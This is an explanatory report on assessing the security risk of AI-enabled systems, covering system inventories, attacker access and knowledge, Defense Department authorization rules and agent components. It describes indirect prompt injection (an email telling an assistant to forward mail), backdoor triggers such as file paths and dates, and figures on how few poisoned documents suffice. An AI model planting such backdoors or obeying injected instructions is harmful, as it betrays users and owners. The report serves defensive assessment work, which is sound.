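# Defining an AI-enabled system for security risk assessment: its parts, its access points and what the attacker knows

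## What a security assessment of an AI-enabled system must establish

An AI-enabled system is an IT system in which one or more AI models work alongside ordinary software, data, hardware and people. Examples include a bank's fraud detector and an email program with an assistant that reads messages and drafts replies. A security risk assessment of such a system is a reasoned judgment of how an attacker could do harm through it, how achievable each attack would be against the system as built, and how bad the result would be. To make that judgment, the assessor needs to know what the system consists of, where and when an attacker can reach it, and how much the attacker knows about it. Examining the model alone is not enough, because a change in any of these may make an attack that looked trivial impossible, or the reverse.

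### Models, training and use

A model turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the label "stop sign" or a question into a paragraph of text. Programmers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training algorithm sets them from examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with the right answer. The algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the right answer, computes the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The final weights are what the model has learned.

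That is the training stage. In the deployment stage the weights normally stay put and the model handles inputs it has never seen. For an attacker the difference is large. Someone who alters training examples can change the weights, and with them the answers that later users get. Someone who alters an input to the finished model changes the answer to that input and leaves the model as it was. (Systems that retrain on data from the field blur the line, since today's input becomes tomorrow's training example.)

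*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Language models are generative. Their developers usually train them first on huge quantities of internet text and then on smaller sets of examples that steer their behavior. In use, a language model rarely receives the user's question alone. The application may put the developer's standing instructions before the question, add documents from a database (retrieval), and feed back the results of tools such as a web browser. Instructions and data all reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker who can get text into the data can try to pass it off as an instruction.

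### What a risk assessment produces

Assessors of AI systems use risk assessment vocabulary that predates the current wave of AI. A common reference is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing AI agents (systems that let a model act through tools), takes its list of threat sources from that guide.

An asset is anything the organization values, such as its reputation, its machines or, in the email assistant example, the mailbox. A threat is a circumstance or event that could cause harm through the system, such as an outsider trying to access private mail. A vulnerability is a weakness the outsider could exploit. For example, the assistant might follow instructions it finds in incoming messages. Impact is the size of the harm if the attempt succeeds.

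The remaining element of a classic assessment, according to NIST, is likelihood. Its 2012 guide combines an estimate of whether anyone will start the attack within a given period with an estimate of whether the attack, once started, will do damage. For a human adversary, the assessor considers intent, capability and targeting. Some recent work on AI drops part of this. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) defines feasibility as what an attacker is able to do against the controls in place, and does not estimate intent or how often attacks occur. This narrower definition is practical because an assessor can inspect controls but can only guess at intent. However, a high feasibility score does not mean an attack is likely, since attackers may not attempt even an easy attack.

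Assessors combine feasibility and impact into a rating for each attack, using methods that vary widely, and the ratings help the organization decide what to fix first. NIST warns against treating the ratings as more precise than they are. They depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors, and they go out of date as the system, its surroundings and the threats change.

### The main attacks and the goals they serve

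In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong answer. In a common example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a classifier misread it, while a driver still recognizes it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, or the model itself before deployment, so that the model later misbehaves. For example, a spammer who can plant messages in the mail a filter learns from can make the filter misjudge later messages.

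Even people who know the field well confuse poisoning with evasion. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, gives a sticker on a stop sign as a simple example of data poisoning. By the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues it is evasion, because the classifier has finished training and only the object in front of the camera has changed. It would be poisoning if the attacker got photographs of such signs, with the wrong label, into the training set. The distinction matters because the attacker in this example needs access to the sign for evasion but to the developer's data for poisoning.

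A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an image classifier might work normally except on photographs containing a small white square, which it assigns to a class the attacker chose. The attacker therefore usually has to act twice, first to plant the behavior and later to present the trigger.

Other attackers use privacy attacks to recover information about the training data from a model's behavior. If a hospital trains a model on the patients in a study of a rare disease, anyone who can work out that a neighbor's record was in the training set almost certainly knows the neighbor's diagnosis. Attackers can also copy the model itself, which is called model extraction. For example, a customer of a paid prediction service can send it many queries and use the answers to build a copy, which may perform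 much like the original without being identical to it.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a language model will later read. For example, an attacker might send an email containing instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. The attacker never uses the assistant directly, and the person harmed is often its user.

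Security engineers conventionally classify attacks by which of three properties they damage. Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends, availability means that users can get its services when they need them, and confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Vassilev and colleagues use the same classification but follow machine-learning usage in calling confidentiality "privacy", so the word covers the model's secrets as well as those of the people in its training data.

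| Attack family | When the attacker acts | Goals it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Training | Integrity, availability |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment to present the trigger | Mainly integrity |
| Privacy attacks | Deployment | Confidentiality of training data |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Confidentiality of the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Integrity, availability, confidentiality |

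Poisoning appears under two goals because an attacker can use it either to change a few chosen answers or to make the whole model useless. Indirect prompt injection can serve all three goals. The planted text might make an assistant summarize a document falsely, stop it from using its search tool, or cause it to send private data to an outside address. The energy-latency attack targets only availability, with queries that take far more time and power to process than normal ones. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs. A backdoor can also serve that goal if its trigger is a phrase that turns the restrictions off.

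### Access is one thing and knowledge another

Each of these attacks requires certain access, meaning something the attacker can read, change or query. How well the attack works may also depend on what the attacker knows about the system's internals. Attackers often have much of one and little of the other, so access and knowledge don't form a single scale from outsider to insider.

The defenses available to an AI-enabled system depend on what an attacker knows about the model and what access they have to it. If a company runs a language model whose weights are public, an attacker can study a copy in full but may still have no way to alter the company's copy, or even to query it if only employees can use it. Because the weights are already public, the company has to rely on restricting access. A customer of a cloud service can query the model freely without knowing how the provider built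 it. The provider can withhold technical details, limit queries, or do both.

Published schemes differ in how they separate an attacker's access from the attacker's knowledge. Gadepally and colleagues describe attacks along three dimensions: access, agenda and attack pipeline. Agenda is what the adversary wants, anything from lowering a model's confidence to taking control of the system. Attack pipeline is where the attack occurs, such as a sensor that collects data or the weights of the model. They define access as the information or knowledge about the system that an adversary can get, so it is hard to distinguish, on that dimension, an insider who can overwrite a file from an outsider who has only read the design. The pipeline dimension helps somewhat because it locates the attack, but it does not establish whether a particular attacker could get there. Gadepally and colleagues offer the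 scheme as guidelines and acknowledge that the dimensions overlap.

Six years later, Vassilev and colleagues listed capabilities and knowledge separately. Capabilities are mostly forms of control. With predictive AI, an attacker may control the training data (with or without its labels), the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at deployment, or may only be able to send queries. With generative AI, an attacker may also control resources, such as web pages, that the model takes in while it runs. Knowledge ranges from full (white-box) through partial (gray-box) to little or none (black-box). The two categories overlap, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge, because an attacker who can read the training data or the code, but change neither, gains knowledge that makes stronger attacks possible.

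More recent papers differ on whether to separate what attackers know from what they can access. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists black-, gray- and white-box attackers under knowledge but defines them largely by which assets they can access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats position, knowledge and goal as separate dimensions. This lets it class GCG, a technique that uses a language model's internals to compute text that defeats its restrictions, as white-box in knowledge and external in position. Such an attacker knows everything about the model but has no access to the system around it, a combination that a single scale can't represent.

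The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary protections. But it also noted that an attacker can prepare such an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against the protected one. An assessment that records only that the attacker has no access to the protected model would miss this risk.

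Conventional security tests describe an attacker's access by recording things like network position, login status and privilege level. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues for also recording what the attacker can influence. A member of the public may control a prompt or an uploaded file, a remote attacker may control the text of a web page, an employee may control the labels on data, and somebody standing near a camera may control the light that falls on the scene. None of these people needs administrator rights. The assessment must establish whether a feasible path leads from what they control to the part of the system that produces its behavior. Checking for such a path helps assessors avoid both assuming that attackers can rewrite a model at will and dismissing anything that arrives through an ordinary interface.

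### Why the scope comes first

The assessor has to decide which attacks count before describing attackers. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They acknowledge that many AI systems are also open to traditional attacks, including attacks on the platforms that host them, but leave these to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They also do not address how an organization should decide whether to build or use AI given these risks. This scope is sensible for a taxonomy but would be incomplete for an assessment of a whole system.

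Suppose a thief steals an administrator's password, logs in to the server where a bank keeps the next version of its fraud detector, and alters the weights so that the model ignores transfers to one account. The NIST taxonomy covers altering the weights, which is model poisoning, but not stealing the password. An assessment of only the machine-learning side would assume the thief already controls the model, so it could not establish how feasible the attack is. An assessment of only the conventional side would find a weak login on a server but miss that it could lead to undetected fraud. NIST explained in 2012 that analyzing vulnerabilities as a set is more useful than analyzing them one by one, because some become exposed only after an attacker has exploited others.

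The National Academies committee wrote that traditional threats, such as software flaws, insiders and network weaknesses, "frequently dominate" those specific to AI. This was an expert judgment about Air Force systems in 2023, not a count of incidents. It is less certain to hold for an email assistant that acts on messages from strangers, because an attacker can reach the assistant just by sending an email. The committee also described attacks that bypass conventional defenses, for instance by altering the scene in front of a sensor. An assessment must therefore cover both kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues likewise expect that securing AI systems will require methods from both conventional and AI security.

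The scope of an assessment must stay fixed once it is chosen. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* fixes a snapshot of the system, a set of artifacts and the scoring rules for each run. Without a fixed scope, two assessors could rate the same attack differently because only one of them counted the hosting server. The National Academies committee gives the example of an object-detection model that is part of a larger targeting system for a weapons platform. Depending on how engineers connect the model to the larger system, an attacker may have more or fewer ways to reach it than if it stood alone.

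## The parts of the system and where its boundary lies

Setting the scope of an assessment requires listing the system's parts and deciding which of them to assess. The system boundary separates the parts being assessed from everything else.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US nonprofit research organization MITRE, defines an AI-enabled system as an IT system that uses one or more AI technologies to infer, from its input, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, likewise uses "AI system" for software and hardware in which the AI is one component. There is much less agreement about how to divide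 the system into parts.

### Four inventories of the same system

Kressel and colleagues wrote for people who assess US federal systems and must choose security controls, meaning safeguards such as access restrictions and event logs, from a catalog that NIST maintains. They divide a system into four elements:

- The environment is the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage.
- The AI platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
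- The AI model is the program, with its algorithms, that turns input into output.
- AI data is the data used for training and tuning models.

They call the set of four elements comprehensive, so an assessor must address every risk in at least one of them. For each threat, they list the controls that apply to each element. The destruction or corruption of a model, for example, calls for controls in all four.

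The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) divides a system into only two parts. The infrastructure layer hosts the model and provides computing power, storage, network connections and services such as security monitoring. The AI model consists of an algorithm and a data set. Two parts are enough for the guide's main purpose of establishing what needs an official's approval before a system goes into operation.

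To survey where attackers can strike, Smith and Ingram list five components: learned models, specialized data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Software infrastructure means the frameworks developers use to build models, such as PyTorch. The run-time environment is the software that lets a model use the hardware it runs on. That hardware may be a cluster of powerful processors during training and a small device in a vehicle afterwards.

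Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) give the oldest and most detailed of the four inventories in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They wanted to extend existing risk assessment tools to cover machine learning, in particular MulVAL, a program that works out the sequences of steps an attacker could take through a network. They used platforms at Uber and Google as their reference and listed fifteen assets of a production pipeline, the largely automated process that turns live data into a working model and keeps it up to date.

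In a bank's fraud detector, the fifteen assets would fit together roughly as follows. Transactions collect in a data lake, a large store of raw data. Software extracts the relevant records, validates them and prepares them for training, and people or programs label them as fraudulent or legitimate. A feature store holds the model's possible inputs, such as a customer's average payment, and a selection step picks which to use. Training produces the model file, which goes into a repository. Offline evaluation measures the model on data it has not seen, offline validation checks that it beats a baseline, and online validation compares it with the current model on a small share of live data. Model serving answers requests from the bank's payment software, while monitoring checks for a decline in the model's performance.

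People often study attacks in a research setting that lacks much of this, where a data scientist typically works by hand on one computer with a fixed dataset. The research pipeline has six of the thirteen components that Bitton and colleagues compare, while the production pipeline has twelve. The research pipeline has no feature store, model repository, serving component or performance monitoring, so an attack study based on it can't show what happens when someone tampers with them.

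| Scheme | Parts | What it shows well | What it leaves without a clear place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kressel and colleagues | Environment, AI platform, AI model, AI data | Which controls apply to which part | Prompts and retrieved documents |
| DoD | Infrastructure layer, AI model | What needs approval, and what crosses the boundary | The step at which an attacker could alter data or a model |
| Smith and Ingram | Learned models, specialized data, software infrastructure, run-time environment, hardware | Attacks on processors and on the conversion of a model for a new device | The business systems that act on the model's output |
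| Bitton and colleagues | Fifteen assets, from data lake to performance monitoring | The exact step at which data or a model could change | Hardware, and the prompts, retrieval and tools of a language model |

Suppose someone at the bank relabels a set of fraudulent transactions as legitimate. Kressel and colleagues would place this under AI data, and Smith and Ingram under specialized data. In the DoD scheme, the data set belongs to the model but the disk that holds it belongs to the infrastructure layer, so two teams may each expect the other to protect the data. The fifteen assets are more useful here because they lead an assessor to ask where the change happened. A false record in the data lake must pass validation before it reaches the model, but one written directly to the feature store may bypass that step, and different employees probably have write access to the two.

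Fifteen assets take longer to document than two, and the list assumes an organization that trains its own models. A company that buys a finished model may have no data lake or labeling process to record. The list also leaves out hardware, which is easier to defend because Bitton and colleagues were extending a tool that already represented computers and networks.

None of the four schemes treats people as a separate part of the system, although employees label data, approve payments and hold passwords. Kressel and colleagues treat insiders as a threat, however, and assign controls against them to all four elements. Sensors are also hard to classify. Bitton and colleagues consider an attacker who manipulates what a camera captures, but they don't include the camera among their fifteen assets. Kressel and colleagues put such physical attacks under the environment, and note that access to sensors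 in the field is generally harder to control than access to the computers that host a system.

### Prompts and retrieved documents

Kressel and colleagues explicitly cover language models, but their definition of AI data includes only data used for training and tuning, so it leaves out a user's prompt or an email that an assistant reads while answering a question.

Their table of threats lists controls against indirect prompt injection under the AI platform only. For direct prompt injection, in which the attacker submits the malicious prompt to the system instead of hiding it in other content, it also lists a control under the environment. It lists none under the model or the data for either attack. But the framework also has interview questions for system owners, and several are about how the owner detects or prevents prompt injection in the AI data. Two assessors could therefore file the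 same malicious email under different elements if one worked from the threat table and the other from the interview questions.

Both assessors would at least consider the attack. The inventory is the greater danger, because someone who lists AI data strictly by the definition will record the training sets and omit the mailbox. For an email assistant built on a purchased model, the mailbox may be the only large body of data the company controls, and outsiders can write to it.

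Smith and Ingram avoid this problem by discussing natural-language inputs and retrieved documents under specialized data. But they also include in that category a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software, that let attackers run their own code. Although the attack arrived as text, the flaw was in the framework's code, so a company that looked only at its data would not have fixed it.

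The simplest remedy is to keep two lists, one of training data and one of the inputs the model receives during use. Inputs later used for retraining belong on both.

### The Defense Department's boundary rule

DoD policy forbids operating any of the department's systems without a current authorization, which is a formal decision by an authorizing official to accept the system's remaining risk. The system's boundary determines what that decision covers. For an AI system, work on the model can run in parallel with work on the infrastructure.

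1. The system's owner draws the authorization boundary at the infrastructure layer, with the model inside it.
2. The owner takes the infrastructure layer through NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that includes selecting, implementing and assessing controls. If the official accepts the remaining risk, the layer receives an authorization to operate.
3. A team examines the model through a lighter process called Assess Only, which the department uses for technology below the level of a whole system. The model gets no authorization of its own. The team instead collects evidence, including how the department acquired the model, how the team manages changes to it and how it performed in tests.
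4. The team adds this evidence to the infrastructure layer's authorization package. An assessor reviews the package, and the official makes the final decision.
5. The owner evaluates connections that cross the boundary, including the data streams on which the system depends. Each outside system that interacts with the AI system needs an interconnection security agreement, which sets out the technical and security requirements for the connection.

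One reason for these agreements is that defenders might otherwise mistake the AI system's activity for an intruder's. For example, an assistant that opens thousands of files in a minute could easily look like someone stealing data.

Under the rule, a model gets its boundary only from its host. This makes sense because the host determines much of what affects risk, such as who can send queries and where the answers go. The same model may therefore need to be considered separately in each place it runs. On a server the department owns, the owner authorizes the hardware through the full process. In a cloud, the owner follows the department's cloud security requirements. A small device in the field may have its own authorization package or be covered by a larger system's, and the evidence about the model goes into whichever package covers the device.

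If scans find serious vulnerabilities that the team can't fix before deployment, the official may refuse authorization or approve the system anyway and justify the decision in a written plan that records the remaining risk. An authorization is therefore evidence that somebody accepted the risk, but it doesn't necessarily mean the risk is small.

Many organizations rent a model from a provider instead of hosting it themselves. Kressel and colleagues observe that responsibility for a control is then usually shared. For instance, the provider might protect the stored weights while the customer decides which employees may use the assistant. They want the organization to determine which parts of each control it inherits from the provider and which it must implement itself. Otherwise, each side can assume that the other is checking for malicious inputs.

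### When the model is swapped or retrained

Because the authorization belongs to the infrastructure layer, a DoD organization can usually add a model to an approved system without seeking a new authorization. The cybersecurity team must still check that the model does not introduce unacceptable risk, scan for vulnerabilities, and add evidence about the model's source, training and test results to the authorization package. The authorizing official decides whether the change requires a new authorization. According to the guide, it should if the system's risk posture has changed.

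This arrangement lets an organization replace a model quickly, which is valuable when better ones appear every few months. But a new model can change the risk even when everything around it stays the same. Suppose a company gives its email assistant permission to send messages, but the original model is so unreliable with that tool that employees rarely use it. If a more capable replacement uses the tool well, a successful prompt injection can do much more damage. An assessor who checked only the new model's file and the old infrastructure would miss this, so the evidence has to include tests of the new model with the tools it will have.

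Retraining is harder to handle because it can happen constantly. The DoD guide calls on organizations to define the conditions for retraining before the system operates. It also notes that the point at which a model stops learning affects its exposure to attack. If a model keeps learning from live data, an attacker has a continuing opportunity to poison it. Fixing the weights removes that opportunity, but the model's accuracy may decline as the world changes.

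The guide does not set a universal standard for how much evidence is enough. A bank that retrained its fraud detector every night could not practically review each version by hand. It might automate part of the review with the pipeline that Bitton and colleagues describe, which already validates the data, evaluates each new model and compares it with the old one. The bank could keep the results as evidence and call in a person when they fall outside agreed limits. But it would then have to protect the validation and evaluation components. They would be attractive targets, because an attacker who controlled them could get a bad model approved.

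Retraining can also make a model more sensitive. Kressel and colleagues reason that if a locally run model does not change when it processes confidential information, that processing can't cause it to leak the information later. If the model does change, the organization must assume that it now contains the information and protect the model as it would protect the data. A hospital that tuned a public model on patient records, for example, could no longer treat the weights as public. DoD recommends that owners consider, at least at every reauthorization, whether a system's outputs call for a different security category.

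The model in use may differ from the one the team assessed, even if it hasn't been retrained. Smith and Ingram describe how engineers shrink a model to fit a small device by storing its weights less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that this conversion triggers malicious behavior. Tests of the full-size version could miss the problem, so the team should test the version it will deploy.

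When administrators fix a flaw in the infrastructure layer during testing, the DoD guide requires the team to retest the model in case the fix has affected how the model works.

### The parts that an agent adds

Smith and Ingram give the example of an agent that monitors a network, reads its logs, detects something unusual and starts to respond. Such a system has several parts that a fraud detector lacks, and an attacker can alter most of them without changing the model's weights.

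| Part | What it is in an email assistant | What an unauthorized change could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, such as "never send a message without asking" | Remove a restriction for every user |
| Retrieval store | The messages and files that the application searches for relevant text | Put false facts or hidden instructions in front of the model |
| Memory | Notes that the assistant saves for later sessions | Make one successful attack affect later conversations |
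| Tools | Functions for searching, sending mail or opening web pages | Add a harmful action or alter the result of a legitimate one |
| Credentials | The passwords or access tokens that the tools use | Give the assistant access to accounts it doesn't need |
| Other agents | A separate scheduling agent that exchanges messages with the assistant | Pass on instructions that the assistant may trust |

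The system prompt and the memory are both text, but they need different protection. The developer writes the system prompt and can restrict changes to a few employees, as with source code. Memory is useful only if the assistant can write to it during normal use, so an attacker who influences a conversation may influence the memory as well. An inventory should therefore record who can write to each part, directly or through the model.

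Tools and credentials largely determine how much harm an attack can do. Smith and Ingram point out that a malicious query may lead an agent to run database commands if it is connected to a database, or to run code if it has access to a terminal. Kressel and colleagues use the term "excessive agency" for tools, permissions or freedom of action beyond what an AI component needs. Their remedies include limiting these to what is necessary and having the downstream system check that each action is authorized. The downstream check is especially valuable because it does not depend on the model behaving correctly. For example, a mail server that blocks forwarding outside the company will still do so when an injected instruction has led the model to attempt it.

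They also recommend human approval for all actions. This would be safe for an assistant that sends a few messages a day, if people read what they approve, but it would remove most of the benefit of an agent that takes hundreds of small steps. A company could reasonably require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo. The interview questions in their framework cover more routine matters, such as how the platform isolates plugins (add-on tools) from one another and whether AI components stop processing when the user's session ends.

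The DoD boundary rule is also harder to apply to agents. An interconnection security agreement works when the other party is known, such as a payroll system or another agency's database. An assistant with a web browser can reach millions of sites whose owners have signed no such agreement. The assessor can still put the browser tool inside the boundary and every page outside it, then ask what the assistant can do after reading a hostile page. That depends on which other tools and credentials the assistant has at that moment, so assessing each tool in isolation is not enough.

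When a system has several agents, the assessor must also decide whether they share a boundary. If one company runs both the email assistant and the scheduling agent under the same rules, it is reasonable to put them inside one boundary, although the messages between them still need checking. If another company runs the scheduling agent, the assessor should treat its messages as outside input and trust them no more than an email from a stranger.

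### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST has been working on guidance that may eventually settle some of these differences. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), gives models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data as examples of AI system components. None of the four inventories above lists prompts or agents by name.

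The draft follows the functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) rather than building an inventory from these examples. Within each function, it considers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. The part on securing AI systems covers the systems themselves, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. The draft deliberately leaves AI undefined so that it will stay useful as the field changes. An organization could use the draft to check its security program for gaps, but would need another scheme to list the parts of its AI systems.

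People consulted on the draft noticed related problems. NIST lists AI attack surfaces and the need for a consistent taxonomy among the main themes of a January 2026 workshop. It held three more working sessions in April and May and had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In mid-November, however, the project page still gave the document's status as reviewing comments and listed no newer draft. The document is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, following an executive order of September 29, 2026, that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they previously wrote "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not narrow the subject to more advanced systems.

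A companion project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will adapt the agency's control catalog separately for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, systems of several agents, and developers. The project also lists some components to protect, such as training and test data, model weights and configuration settings. So far NIST has published only an annotated outline for predictive models, so organizations that use agents still have to combine older schemes with their own list of parts.

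### Two common errors

Some assessments draw the boundary around the model alone. Software libraries such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox run known attacks against a model and measure how often they succeed. Bitton and colleagues say these libraries can quantify a model's resilience but ignore the environment in which the model runs. Smith and Ingram similarly object that most frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, center on the model.

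Testing only the model may exaggerate the risk by giving the tester access that no real attacker would have, or miss an easier attack on another part of the system. Smith and Ingram describe an attacker who alters normalization, the step that puts numbers on a common scale before they reach the model. In a fraud detector, this could make a payment of $10,000 look like one of $10. The bank would approve the payment even though the model's file was intact and the model passed every robustness test. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who already have access to the surrounding system will often find such methods more practical than a mathematical attack on the model.

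The opposite error is to treat the model as ordinary software. Before Bitton and colleagues extended it, MulVAL described a computer by its installed programs, running services, file permissions and network connections, so it treated a training set like any other file. It could show that an attacker could write to the file, but not how that would affect the model. Altering the training set can change the decisions of a model that later runs on many computers besides the one the attacker reached.

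Ordinary security checks also prove less about a model than about a conventional program. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that nobody has changed the weights since the owner recorded it, but not that the weights were free of a backdoor at that point. A malware scanner can find harmful code packed into a model file, but a backdoor learned in training may consist only of numbers that look like the rest. The interview questions from Kressel and colleagues cover hashes and malware scans, and sensibly add questions about backdoors and resistance to adversarial attacks.

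AI systems also differ from conventional software in how their flaws can be repaired. A programmer can often trace a conventional flaw to particular lines of code and correct them. Megas and colleagues warn that some AI vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data, which makes them hard to mitigate even after someone has found them. The owner may have to retrain the model, restrict what it can do or accept the risk.

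An AI model still needs ordinary software security because it is a file on a computer. Kressel and colleagues define the model as a software program, and most of the controls they recommend are familiar ones such as least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. An assessor should apply those controls to the model and then test its behavior inside the system that will use it.

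## Access while the system is built and supplied

Many people can influence a bank's fraud detector before it checks its first real payment. Some supply data or label transactions, others train the model, and outside developers write the libraries that the bank's engineers download. Each of them has an access point, a place where someone can read or change something that affects the system. Attackers can use the same access points, but not all at the same time. Outsiders who can add to a dataset before training may lose that access once training begins.

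### How access changes from stage to stage

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) compares what an attacker could do to the main assets at three stages. The comparison below is slightly simplified.

| Asset | Data collection | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Read and write | Read only | Absent |
| Model weights | Absent | Write | Read only |
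| Inputs | Write, through collection | Read, in batches | Write, as a user |
| Outputs | Absent | Performance figures only | Full outputs |

The entries reflect what the software at each stage has to do. A training program must read the dataset and write the weights, but it has no reason to change the dataset. This limit protects the data only if the organization enforces it. If the bank runs its training program from an account that can also write to the data store, an intruder who takes over the program can rewrite past transactions. Likewise, the software that runs a deployed model only needs to read the weights, but someone with an administrator's password may be able to replace them.

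The entry for the dataset at deployment is the most doubtful. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reason that developers do not deploy the training set with the model, so an attacker at that stage can't alter it or read it directly. This is usually true of the original examples, but models memorize some of their training data, as the researchers acknowledge, so an attacker may be able to infer parts of it from the model's behavior. Their deployment stage also includes collecting live data for retraining, so users may be able to get their own data into the next training set. They also count the documents that a language model searches as a kind of dataset, and those documents must be present at deployment for retrieval to work.

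An assessor can therefore accept that the original training set is "absent" from the machine that runs the model, but should still ask where the developer keeps other copies. The bank will probably need last year's transactions to train next year's model, and anyone with write access to those records before then can poison the new model.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also divide read and write access more finely. Their most useful category for describing poisoning is "contribute", the ability to add to an asset without being able to read it. Someone who posts a web page that a developer later collects can contribute to a language model's training data, but can't see what else the dataset contains or delete any of it.

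### What an attacker can control during development

Four of the capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list matter most before deployment. Training data control lets an attacker change training examples, model control lets them change the model's parameters, and source code control lets them change the code of the learning algorithm, including any third-party libraries it uses. The fourth, label limit, means that the attacker can't choose the labels of the poisoned examples.

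Under a label limit, the attacker does not control the labels in the training data. The term is a confusing name for a capability because it describes a restriction. For example, a spammer may get messages into the training set of a company's mail filter by sending them to the company, but an employee decides which ones to mark as spam. Researchers call an attack that works under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

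The attacker plants a backdoor through data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the desired answer, so the model learns to connect them. At the bank, a fraudster might get fraudulent payments ending in 37 cents into the training data with the label "legitimate", wait perhaps months for the next version of the model, and then make more such payments. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment.

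An assessor should therefore check both access points, since closing either one may stop the attack. However, the attacker needs access only once if the trigger can appear in ordinary use, as it can in two published designs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing the company name "anthropic" as a trigger. Such paths could easily exist on that company's own computers, so an employee's ordinary request might set off the backdoor. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used a date, so that the model misbehaved once its instructions gave the year as 2026.

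### Collecting data

Who can reach the data at this stage depends mostly on where it comes from. Only a bank's employees and suppliers can write to its transaction records directly, although customers contribute to them with every payment. If developers gather training photographs from roadside cameras, a passerby can alter the scene. Language models are the most exposed, because their developers collect text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

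An attacker who publishes text online cannot be sure that a model will be trained on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in a public comment would reach the training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software that prepares data for an open language model. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750.

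That figure comes from one set of filters, and the team posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked their posts. An attacker could also do better by ignoring pages without comments. The same method ruled out advertisements as a route, because the archive saves each page before the advertisements load.

### Whether poisoning takes a share of the data or a number of documents

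If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to plant more of it. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger dataset doesn't make the attack harder and offers more places to plant them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models saw more clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after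 the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In an earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. The table shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

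| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

This difference can change a feasibility rating. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 155,000 comments into a training set would take nearly 120 million attempts, while getting 250 in would take about 190,000. An assessor could reasonably judge 120 million attempts infeasible for a lone attacker, but someone with a program that posts comments automatically could make 190,000.

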